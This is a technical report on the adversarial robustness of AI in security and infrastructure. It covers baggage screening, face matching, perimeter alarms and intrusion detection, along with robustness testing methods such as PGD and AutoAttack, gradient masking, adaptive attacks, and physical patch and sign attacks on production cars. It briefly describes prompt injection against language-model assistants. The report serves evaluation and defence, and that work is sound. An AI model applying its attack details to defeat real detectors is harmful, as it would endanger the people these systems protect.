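# Adversarial robustness as a condition for deploying AI in infrastructure and security operations

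## Background: AI in infrastructure and security work, and how it can be deceived

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a system keeps working correctly when an attacker chooses its inputs. It matters for AI in infrastructure and security work because these systems often face people who benefit when the system fails, such as a smuggler at a baggage scanner or an intruder at a fence. A model that works well in ordinary use may still fail the first time someone tries to deceive it.

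A test by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, showed how people can deceive an AI detection system. Paul Scharre describes it in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* summarises it. For six days, a squad of Marines walked around in front of a sensor to train its software to detect people approaching. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the sensor and touch it undetected, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one stripped a fir tree and carried it in front of him.

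The game tested the detector's robustness to deliberate tricks, none of which required any knowledge of the software. More footage of Marines walking would have measured only its accuracy, meaning the share of ordinary inputs it gets right. The trial was small and the detector had learned only from people walking, and Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not reflect what AI could do by 2023. Part of the failure came from what Scharre calls distributional shift, in which a model receives data unlike its training data. This can happen without an attacker, but an attacker looks for such gaps, so they matter even if they are rare in everyday footage.

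*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) tested person-detection systems on volunteers going about normal activities, first in ordinary clothes and then wearing a printed pattern that the researchers had computed to evade detection. Almost everything else was held constant. The systems located the volunteers correctly without the pattern and missed them with it, at several distances and with the body turned up to 30 degrees to either side. An accuracy test using only the ordinary-clothes footage would not have revealed this weakness.

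### What the systems take in and what they decide

In baggage screening, a model receives X-ray images or computed tomography (CT) scans, which combine many X-ray views into a three-dimensional picture. It marks shapes that resemble weapons or other prohibited items. Frankfurt Airport started using such software at its checkpoints around the turn of 2026, and staff there make the final decision about each item. Future Travel Experience's *Fraport deploys intelligent AI-powered technology for monitoring at aviation security checkpoints* (2026) describes this as a first in Europe. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) also keeps people in charge, but it wants the software to let officers concentrate on bags that trigger an alarm, as the United States told other governments in ICAO's *U.S. Transportation Security Administration Use Cases for Artificial Intelligence and Machine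 Learning* (2026). If officers work that way, a bag that the model wrongly passes gets less human attention than before. Buyers have little evidence of how well the software works. Independent checks of vendors' claims have been difficult, according to the EU Global Threats programme's *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (2026), and developers are short of training images for rare items such as gun parts.

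Face recognition at a gate compares two pictures to check whether they show the same person. TSA's *Touchless ID* describes lanes where volunteers don't have to show a passport because the system matches a live photo with a stored one. TSA planned to extend these lanes to 65 airports, according to Aviation Week's *TSA Expanding Touchless Facial Recognition To 65 Airports*. TSA's *Facial Recognition Technology* explains that scanners at other checkpoints help officers confirm that an ID is genuine and look up the traveller's flight and vetting status, and that the officer then directs the traveller to standard, expedited or enhanced screening. Vetting status is tied to identity, so a false match could send someone to a lane based on another person's status.

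Perimeter systems take in video, often together with radar or other sensors, and decide whether to raise an alarm. Sandia National Laboratories developed an algorithm for this, called Deliberate Motion Analytics, with a private partner and support from the US Energy Department's nuclear office (Sandia National Laboratories, 2025). The algorithm uses a target's purposeful movement to tell intruders from natural causes of alarms (Horowitz, 2026, *Topical Report for DMA*). On one rainy day at a fenced perimeter, radar and video produced about 5,000 alarms, while the fused system produced no nuisance alarms (Sandia National Laboratories, 2023). This helps guards, who would otherwise learn to ignore the alarm. However, the result measures ordinary performance, and an intruder who knows that the algorithm weighs deliberate motion might adapt to it.

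In network intrusion detection, a model examines logs and traffic records and decides which events look abnormal enough to send to an analyst. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) traces the use of AI to scan security logs back to the 1990s. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs a tool of this kind for its own security operations centre. Its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2024), listed the tool in its public inventory of AI uses.

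Power stations, waterworks and factories also use operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor or control physical processes. Models in these systems use readings such as temperature, pressure, flow and voltage to detect departures from the normal pattern or estimate when a machine will need repair.

Language-model assistants are the newest type of AI in this work. They take in text, such as a question, a procedure or a batch of threat reports, and return an answer, a summary or a recommendation. TSA staff, for instance, use a chatbot to look up operating procedures on their phones. Some assistants can also take actions. Language-model assistants are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in text the model reads to make it act against its operator's purpose. In 2024, Crichton and colleagues found no explicit example of generative AI in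 OT, partly because operators feared errors in critical equipment. They also warned that many official reports did not make clear which type of AI an operator was using, or whether a listed use existed outside a laboratory.

### Which models sit near the machinery

The kind of model affects how an attacker can reach it and what happens if they do. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), a joint document from nine security agencies in seven countries, sorts AI uses by the Purdue Model. This common scheme divides a plant's equipment and networks into levels, from the sensors at the bottom to the corporate network at the top.

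| Level | What sits there | Examples of AI use | Typical kind of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train models or identify large deviations | Mainly predictive |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers and remote terminal units | Local anomaly detection, load balancing, maintaining a known safe state | Small, pre-trained predictive models |
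| 2: local supervision | Control-room systems and operator displays for one process or line | Early signs of equipment trouble, with alerts to operators | Mainly predictive |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems and stores of past readings | Predicting maintenance needs, recommendations to operators | Mainly predictive |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office IT | Improving workflows, detecting threats across office and plant data | Language models and agents, among others |

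The agencies included both established and potential uses, so the table does not measure current deployment. Predictive models run close to the equipment, where a wrong output can affect a physical process within one or two steps, but an attacker must first influence a sensor or data feed. Language models run mostly in the office network, which is further from the equipment but much more exposed to text written by outsiders. This separation is weaker than the levels suggest, because recommendations also pass down to operators. CISA and its partners advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

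### The terms of an attack

An adversarial input is one that somebody has made or altered to cause a model to err. The Marines' cardboard box and the computed pattern on a volunteer's shirt are both examples. Calling a system robust against such inputs means little without a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, what they know, what they can change and what resources they have.

*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) gives an example of an attacker who wants to evade a person detector in a surveillance system. The attacker can change only a patch on or near the body, which the camera may capture from different angles and distances. The attacker designs the patch with full knowledge of one detector, then has to defeat other detectors without knowing how they work.

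That last point combines two basic categories of attack, white-box and transfer. A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the model's design and parameters. Few real attackers have this knowledge, and researchers assume it mainly to find out how a system fares in the worst case, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US standards institute NIST. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the input on a substitute model and then uses it on a target whose inner workings they don't know. Keeping a product's design secret therefore protects it less than a buyer might hope.

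An adaptive attack is designed with the target's defence in mind. Suppose a vendor adds a filter that catches last year's adversarial patches. The filter will do well in a test that uses those patches, but an attacker who knows about it will design new ones to evade it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that did well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones.

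Testers usually summarise results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. The rate depends on whether that goal is a model-level success, which means fooling the model's output, or a system-level success, which means making the whole system fail at its task. The system includes the model, other sensors, the staff and any fallback, the non-AI procedure or safe state that takes over when the AI cannot be relied on. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) shows how much the two kinds of success can differ. A person who vanishes from a single video frame may gain nothing if the tracking software picks up the same identity a moment later, or if a thermal camera also covers the scene. Conversely, an attack that looks modest frame by frame may do more harm if it makes the tracker confuse two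 people for a long time.

Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, using masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. That figure does not measure how many attempts succeeded. They also describe a commercial detector of phishing pages that passed 4,600 uncertain cases to human analysts. Researchers identified 100 of these as adversarial inputs. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had needed advanced mathematics.

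### Why small changes can mislead a model

An attacker may need to change an input only slightly to fool a model. The idea has roots in theoretical work from 1988, and in 2004 researchers fooled simple spam filters. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the same weakness in the neural networks that were then transforming image recognition. Biggio and colleagues independently found a similar method that year. For an image x, Szegedy's group searched for the smallest change r that would make the network assign a chosen wrong label to x + r. They called the altered images "adversarial examples", still the usual term in research papers.

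The changes were often too small to notice. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, a typical change of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise more than fifteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. The direction of a change therefore mattered far more than its size, and testing with even heavy random noise would not have revealed the problem.

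Szegedy and colleagues also tested inputs made to fool one network on other networks. This was the origin of the transfer attack. Between 2% and 87% of the altered images of digits fooled the second model, depending on the pair of models.

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used simple arithmetic to explain adversarial examples in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker changes every value by a tiny amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, every change pushes the total in the same direction. With n input values and weights of average magnitude m, the total moves by ε × m × n.

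Suppose a linear model multiplies each of an image's 100,000 values by a weight of size 0.01 and adds up the results. Changing every value by 0.007, each in the direction that raises the total, moves the total by 7, which may be enough to change the answer. In the set-up used by Goodfellow and colleagues, 0.007 is roughly the smallest step that an ordinary digital image can record. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.02. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear overall, behave linearly enough for the same method to work on them. In their simplest demonstration, a linear model that told 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on altered ones. The change was larger in that case, at 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale, but people could still read the digits.

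The researchers also tried a remedy called adversarial training, which adds adversarial inputs with their correct labels to the training data. One network's error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. This was a large improvement, but more than one attack in six still succeeded, and the result applies to the quick attack method used in training.

Researchers still disagree about the underlying cause. An influential explanation from 2019 is that models rely on patterns that predict the right answer in ordinary data but do not survive small changes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the features interfere with one another and an attacker can exploit the interference. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) links the two explanations. In an experiment with artificial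 data, where the fragile patterns were known in advance, adversarial training made the network drop exactly those patterns, which left fewer features to share its neurons.

No theory yet lets an operator predict a model's weak points. Most defences are in use because they seem to work, and Vassilev and colleagues note that the widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proof that parts of cryptography have. A partial exception is the robustness certificate, a mathematical guarantee that a model's output will not change when its input changes within a stated range.

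Attackers can also poison the data a model learns from, or steal a model by working out its design or parameters. This report covers attacks on the inputs of a model already in use. Three questions about these attacks matter in deciding whether a system should go into service: what robustness tests show, how much of a laboratory or simulation result carries over to a working site with its own cameras, networks and staff, and what anyone can certify. Certification here means either a mathematical proof or a conformity certificate, in which an assessment body states that a product or organisation meets a standard or scheme.

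## How a robustness test produces its numbers

A robustness test searches for inputs that make a model fail and counts how often the search succeeds. The result depends on how well the tester searches, so the same model can score very differently in two tests. Researchers have developed the method mainly on image classifiers, and much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as cat, truck and airplane. Classifying these pictures is far easier than reading an X-ray of a suitcase, but the steps of a robustness test are the same for both tasks.

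### From threat model to score

The tester first defines the threat model. In the most common version, the attacker wants the model to give any wrong answer, knows everything about the model and can edit the image file directly. The tester then limits how much the attacker may change the image. Most tests let the attacker change every pixel's colour values, each by at most a small amount, ε. For CIFAR-10 the usual ε is 8/255. Digital images normally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker can move each value by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the full range.

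A test can also limit the number of pixels an attacker may change. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) allows only 5 to 20 in a small image. According to Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) in *Position*, researchers like limits of this general kind because they make attacks easy to compute and roughly match what people can notice. If the change is too small to alter what the picture shows, a new answer from the model must be a mistake.

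The tester searches for a change to each test image that would make the model misclassify it. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly both before and after the attack. Images that the model misclassified before any attack therefore also lower robust accuracy.

The attack success rate is harder to compare between tests, because testers use different denominators. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) reduced a model's accuracy on a 100-class dataset from 64.1% to 47.9%. They counted every wrong answer under attack as a success, which gives a rate of 52%. If they had calculated the rate only over the images that the model originally got right, it would have been about 25%.

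### How the search works

Let x be the image, y its correct label, f the model and δ the change. The loss L is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. The attacker's problem is to

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The altered values must also stay within the range of a valid image. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so nobody can try every combination. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes the gradient of the loss, which shows for each pixel value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. It then moves every value a small step α in the harmful direction, pulls back any value that has gone past the limit, and repeats:

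δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L), −ε, +ε)

Here ∇L is the gradient at the current altered image, and "clip" is the projection, which pulls the change back within the limit. Suppose ε is 8/255, α is 2/255 and δ starts at zero. A pixel value whose gradient stays positive reaches the limit after four steps and stays there while the others continue to adjust. The quick attack by Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step. Taking several steps helps because the gradient changes as the image changes.

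*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used ten steps of this size to produce images for adversarial training, and 40 steps in most of its tests.

PGD can fail for reasons that have little to do with robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found problems with both its fixed step size and the usual loss. When a model is almost certain of the right answer, the loss can become so flat that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and the search has no direction to follow. This happened with one defended model, which kept an accuracy of 79.67% under an improved version of PGD that used the usual loss, while other attacks brought it down to about 41%. Dividing all the model's scores by a constant, which changes none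 of its answers, made PGD work much better.

Croce and Hein therefore built AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls. One of these uses the usual loss, and the other uses a loss that rescaling cannot flatten and aims at nine wrong labels in turn. The remaining attacks work differently. FAB looks for the smallest change that flips the answer, while Square Attack ignores gradients and makes up to 5,000 random trial changes per image, keeping those that help. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly every time:

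robust accuracy = (1/N) × Σᵢ minⱼ cᵢⱼ

N is the number of images, and cᵢⱼ is 1 if the model classifies image i correctly under attack j and 0 if it doesn't. The case j = 0 means no attack. Taking the minimum means that an image counts as misclassified if even one attack succeeds.

Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 published models that involved no randomness. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than its designers had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight of those. One model had 89.48% accuracy under one of the four attacks and 0% under another.

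AutoAttack is still the usual starting point. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, its variety of attacks and its automatic checks that each search has run to completion. Small departures from the standard procedure can change the score. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB and used only a quarter of the test images, and its scores were about half a point higher than those on the public leaderboard.

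### How knowledge and change size affect the score

Croce and Hein's results for one model on ImageNet, a benchmark of larger photographs, show how much the attacker's knowledge matters. The model's accuracy was 63.4% without an attack, 46.8% under Square Attack, which needs only the model's output scores, and 27.7% under the strongest single white-box attack. Keeping the parameters secret would have helped the defender, but an attacker without them still made the model misclassify about a quarter of the images it had classified correctly.

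The permitted change matters at least as much. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) used improved versions of PGD to test one small network design on CIFAR-10, after ordinary training and after adversarial training.

| Largest change to a pixel value | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.36% | 84.59% |
| 1/255 | 49.09% | 81.10% |
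| 2/255 | 4.86% | 77.72% |
| 4/255 | 0.00% | 68.88% |
| 8/255 | 0.00% | 49.12% |
| 16/255 | Not tested | 11.97% |

The ordinary model was almost ten points more accurate than the adversarially trained one without an attack, but it was nearly useless against changes of 2/255. The adversarially trained model's accuracy fell much more slowly, though doubling the limit, ε, from 8/255 to 16/255 still removed about three quarters of what remained. A robust accuracy figure therefore means very little unless its ε is reported too.

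### How repeated tries add up

A real attacker may be able to try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When tries are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

An attack that succeeds on 1% of tries has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, 63% in 100 and 95% in 300. Repetition matters most where tries are cheap and anonymous, as they can be when an attacker sends text prompts to a language model.

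Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose that one weapon design in every hundred always gets past a baggage scanner and the other 99 never do. A smuggler who picks one design at random and tries it 100 times has a 1% chance of success, because every attempt repeats the first result. A smuggler who picks at random again before each of the 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A test that tried each design once would give a 1% success rate, which doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

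Attackers who learn from earlier tries can have a higher chance of success than the formula gives. Square Attack, for example, builds each trial change on the ones that helped before, so its thousandth try is much more likely to succeed than its first. Detection lowers the chance, because a smuggler whom staff catch on the second try can't make a third. An operator who wants to use the formula needs to know whether attackers can vary their method, whether they can see each result, and how many times they can fail before they are stopped.

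### Why a weak attack makes a defence look strong

PGD finds a change to the input that produces a high loss, but it can't guarantee that no worse change exists. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and it can be higher either because the search was poor or because the model is better.

Many early defences benefited from this without their designers realising it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, where the attacker gets no useful gradient from the model even though harmful changes exist nearby. Some defences passed the image through a step that has no usable gradient, some added randomness, and some chained so many computations together that the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and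 colleagues replaced the step that had no usable gradient with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, or averaged over the randomness. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

They also listed warning signs that a tester can check for: a single-step attack beats a repeated one, an attack without access to the model beats one with full access, or random guessing finds failures that a gradient search misses. The attack success rate should also rise as the permitted change grows, reaching 100% when there is no limit.

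*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) turned such lessons into guidelines, including the use of adaptive attacks, but these were not enough on their own. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini et al., 2020) showed how to break thirteen defences whose designers had already tried to test them adaptively. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated.

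For example, Zhang and colleagues tested a defence that combines several noisy versions of an image at different resolutions and merges the predictions of several layers of the network. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88.9% without an attack and 61.8% under AutoAttack, which would have been a respectable result if the attack had been strong enough. To check the attack, they rebuilt the model's last layer so that a small harmful change was certain to exist for every image. The original attack code found one only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to support any conclusion about the defence.

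They then adapted the attack to the defence, using only existing techniques. PGD with 500 steps brought accuracy down to 54.0%. The rule for combining the layers' predictions was masking the gradient, so they generated the altered images on a copy of the model that used a plain average instead, and accuracy fell to 32.6%. Averaging over the model's randomness reduced it to 27.5%, and further tuning to 11.3%. They used only 100 test images, but a fall of 50 points is far too large to be due to the small sample.

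Attack code can also contain errors that make a defence look weaker than it is. In an earlier version of the study, Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found a bug that let the changes to the images grow to ten times the permitted size. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program, which a buyer could require in a test contract.

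Current practice combines standard and adaptive tests. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, ranks models by AutoAttack results and invites adaptive tests as a complement. It is meant to show the lowest figure anyone has found for each model. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a tool that screens a model for signs of gradient masking before the main test and then tries several kinds of permitted change. Such tools can help a tester decide where to look, but someone still has to study the particular defence and design an attack against it.

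### When no attack succeeds

A vendor may report that none of n attack trials succeeded. This does not mean that the success rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the exact upper limit at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were above this limit, the chance of seeing no successes would have been less than 5%. The limit is 25.9% after ten trials, 2.95% after 100 and 0.30% after 1,000. For a large number of trials n, it is close to 3/n. If the true rate were at the limit, an attacker with as many tries as the tester made would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The number of trials needed for approval therefore depends partly on how many tries the site expects attackers to get.

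The calculation covers only the kind of attack in the sample. In Croce and Hein's results, a defence by Xiao and colleagues classified 7,928 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly. FAB broke none of those 7,928, so by the formula its success rate on such images was below 0.04%. Square Attack, with the same limit on the changes, broke 74% of the same images.

More trials with FAB would have tightened the limit without revealing the problem. A statistical limit relies on future attacks resembling the sample, but attackers look for whatever the tester left out. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack method works, because an attacker needs to find only one that does.

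### The best scores so far

A model that Amini and colleagues published in 2024 has the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 75.28% for changes of up to 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still listed it as the most robust model on RobustBench. On ImageNet, Amini and colleagues reached 62.12% for changes of up to 4/255. A knowledgeable attacker can still make the best CIFAR-10 model misclassify about a quarter of the images, on a task where ordinary models make almost no mistakes.

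Even these figures may be slightly too high. Amini and colleagues added a filtering step to an existing model and acknowledge that it masks gradients. Their adaptive attack reduced the filter's benefit only a little, but they ran it on a much smaller network than the record model. Bartoldson and colleagues measured 73.71% for the same model without the filter, so the doubt mainly concerns the point and a half above that.

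The benchmark also has faults. Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members and GPT-4 try to label the 2,629 altered images that fooled their model. They judged 727 invalid because the picture no longer clearly showed the original object. Leaving out invalid images raised the model's score to 79.49%. They also predicted that, with larger models and more data, robust accuracy would plateau near 90%. Reaching human performance with existing methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

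Robust models are also less accurate on ordinary inputs. The record CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, while Bunzel puts the best ordinary model at 99.5%, so the robust model makes roughly thirteen times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking. Part of the gap comes from differences in design, but across the CIFAR-10 models with this limit, Bunzel found an average loss of 7.6 points against similar networks with ordinary training. Most inputs in a checkpoint or control room are not attacks, so an operator would face the extra false alarms and missed detections every day.

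### What the score leaves out

In these tests the attacker edits the captured image. A smuggler can't do that and has to build an object that still works despite the scanner's noise, the angle of the bag and whatever lies on top of the object, so an attack can be much harder than one would expect from the score. Physical trials, including those on commercial vehicles, have to measure directly how well attacks work under physical conditions.

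But the smuggler doesn't have to keep to the 8/255 limit. The Marines' cardboard box changed far more of the image than any of these tests allow. Cullen and colleagues note that the usual limits are unlikely to cover rotating or shifting an image. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work in which changing hue and saturation, but not brightness, cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%. Accuracy under attack at a working site could therefore be higher or lower than the robust accuracy measured in a test.

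The score also measures only whether an attack fools the model, leaving out the other sensors, the guards and any fallback. It does not account for the attacker's time, skill or risk either. AutoAttack runs without any tuning, while the attack by Zhang and colleagues took expert work on one defence, but a successful attack on an image counts the same in both cases. An operator would want to know whether an attack takes an afternoon or six months, and whether a failed attempt could lead to an arrest.

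Finally, every error lowers robust accuracy by the same amount, whether the model mistakes a cat for a dog or a truck for an airplane. In baggage screening, though, a missed gun can lead to deaths, while a false alarm over a hairdryer delays a passenger by a few minutes.

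## Attacks through cameras, lidar and scanners: laboratory and field results

An attacker who can't edit an image file has to put something in front of the sensor, such as a poster beside a road or a beam of laser light. The attack must then pass through several physical steps before it leads to a wrong decision, and it can weaken at each one. Much of the field evidence comes from cars, because researchers can rent a production car and test it as sold, which they can rarely do with an airport's baggage scanner. The detectors that find road signs also work much like those that find people in surveillance video.

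### The steps between a pattern and a decision

An attacker who wants a car to detect a stop sign where there is none might compute a pattern with exact colour values and print it as a poster. The printer can't reproduce every colour, so the pattern changes slightly. Sunlight, shadow and headlights change it again.

Distance then removes detail. The poster's width in the camera image is

width in pixels = F × real width / distance

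where F is the camera's focal length, expressed in pixels. If F is 1,000, a poster 60 cm wide covers 120 pixels at 5 metres but only 20 at 30 metres, so the finer parts of the pattern disappear. Seen from 60 degrees to the side, the poster looks only half as wide.

The camera adds noise, adjusts the brightness and often compresses the image before the detector receives it. If the detector identifies a stop sign, tracking software may compare that result with earlier and later frames before the car shows the sign to the driver or brakes. These steps can weaken an attack, so attackers test each design on a computer at many random sizes and angles and keep the changes that work across most of them.

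Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured some of the losses outdoors in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. They used a text-to-image model to design posters that a detector mistakes for a road sign but most people don't. They filmed the 60 cm posters from up to 30 metres away, with a camera set up like those in Baidu's Apollo self-driving system. The table gives the share of video frames in which the detector detected the false sign.

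| Light | False stop sign | False 5 km/h limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny (about 18,000 lux) | 85.4% | 97.7% |
| Cloudy (about 7,000 lux) | 74.7% | 98.8% |
| Night (about 80 lux) | 47.8% | 96.6% |

Darkness removed almost half of the stop-sign poster's effect but hardly any of the speed-limit poster's. The loss from distance varied just as much between detectors. YOLO v4, an older detector, detected the false stop sign in every frame within 5 metres but in only 17% of frames at 25 to 30 metres. Another, Faster R-CNN, detected it in every frame at every distance. Testers therefore can't adjust a laboratory result for poor light or long range by subtracting a standard amount.

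Printing and camera processing also affected these results, but the experiment didn't measure them separately. Ma and colleagues did try further processing of the images before detection, such as compression or blurring. Most of these methods weakened the attack at high strength, but none stopped it reliably. A filter for adversarial patches reduced the attack success rate to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of real signs. A gentler filter kept 97% of real signs but let 83% of the attacks through. Neither filter has a mathematical guarantee, unlike the certified patch defences that a later section covers.

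### Three published attacks on four production cars

A car's camera captures each sign many times as the car approaches, so a rate per video frame doesn't show whether the car will make a mistake. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested complete cars. They borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They identified the cars only by number to protect the manufacturers. Car 1 recognised stop signs, Cars 3 and 4 recognised speed limits, and Car 2 recognised both.

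Wang and colleagues chose three attacks, RP2 (2018), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022), each of which puts a pattern on a real sign to hide it from the detector. These were the only published hiding attacks that had worked in the physical world on models other than the one used to design them. Nobody had released the code, so the team rebuilt all three with advice from the original researchers. On the original models, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE did about as well as the published versions, and the rebuilt SIB did better.

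Wang and colleagues tested three attacks on four cars, which had five sign-reading functions between them. They designed each attack using two public detectors, without access to the cars' software, which gave 30 combinations of attack, detector and function. They tested each combination in three drives at 5 mph, on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver would have needed it. The cars made no mistakes with unaltered signs.

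The attacks failed on all three drives in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded on all three in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, or 6 drives out of 90, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transfer to other research models.

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Drives in which it hid the sign from a production car |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 18.9% | 3 of 30 |
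| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 3 of 30 |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 30 |

The attack with the worst laboratory result worked every time in one combination, while the one with the best never worked, although its designers had reported fooling a production car of an unnamed model. Both successes hid the stop sign from Car 2, which read every altered speed-limit sign correctly. A buyer would have learned very little from published transfer rates about which attack to worry about, and testing either Car 2's stop-sign detection or its speed-limit reading would have been a poor way to predict how the other would perform.

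### How a car's memory changes the odds

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars were storing signs they had detected. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, removed the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Cars 2, 3 and 4 still treated the sign as present in every run. Ordinary tracking software usually drops an object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign's type and position until they had passed it. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization and did not find it in Car 1.

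This memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Call the time a car needs to memorise a sign t. If the sign is visible over a distance d and the car travels at speed v, the number of detection moments is

m = d / (v × t)

A car that sees a sign from 30 metres away, travels at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph) and needs 0.2 seconds to memorise the sign has ten detection moments. If it recognises the real sign in just one of them, the hiding attack has failed. An attack that works with probability p at each moment therefore succeeds overall with probability

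p^m, which is 0.9^10 ≈ 35% when p is 90%.

A false sign has to fool the car only once, so the earlier formula for repeated tries applies. If the sign works with probability q at each moment, its overall chance of success is

1 − (1 − q)^m, which is 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65% when q is only 10%.

An attack that hides a sign nine times out of ten will usually fail, while a fake sign that works one time in ten will usually succeed.

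Both results assume that the moments are independent, but in practice they resemble one another because the pattern and the light stay the same. If all ten moments always had the same outcome, the hiding attack would succeed 90% of the time and the fake 10%. Real rates probably lie between these figures and those for independent moments. The results also depend on the number of moments. Wang and colleagues used two to five in their illustration, and with five independent moments the hiding attack would succeed 59% of the time and the fake 41%.

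An attack's strength also varies with distance, and a hiding attack can fail if it is weak over just one stretch of road. When Wang and colleagues filmed RP2 against the model used to design it, it hid the stop sign in almost every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Its average success rate over all distances was 56.8%. This fell to 6.6% when they accounted for the system's memory of signs it had already detected, at normal road speeds and a range of memorisation times.

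They made the same adjustment for all three attacks on six research models that the attacks had not been designed on. The average success rate fell from 39.1% to 12.6%, much closer to the 6.67% in the car tests. With memory included, the version of SIB that creates false signs succeeded 64.2% of the time on those models, against 12.4% for the version that hides signs.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. All six combinations tried on Car 1 failed even though it had no such memory, and the only car that any attack fooled, Car 2, did have it. Differences between the detectors must also matter, and the manufacturers keep those secret.

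The same reasoning applies to a perimeter alarm that stays on until a guard checks it. An intruder has to avoid detection at every moment, while someone trying to exhaust the guards with false alarms needs to fool the system only once per alarm.

### How far the car results reach

Three drives per combination is a small sample. By the formula in the previous section, no successes in three independent trials are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%, and three successes are compatible with a rate as low as 37%. Wang and colleagues argue that their results are steadier than this suggests because the car observes the sign several times on each drive. That is reasonable, but all those observations share the same printed pattern and weather. More drives would have been difficult. Three per combination already took over two hours for each car, and 30 would have taken at least ten hours,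 by which time the light would have changed completely.

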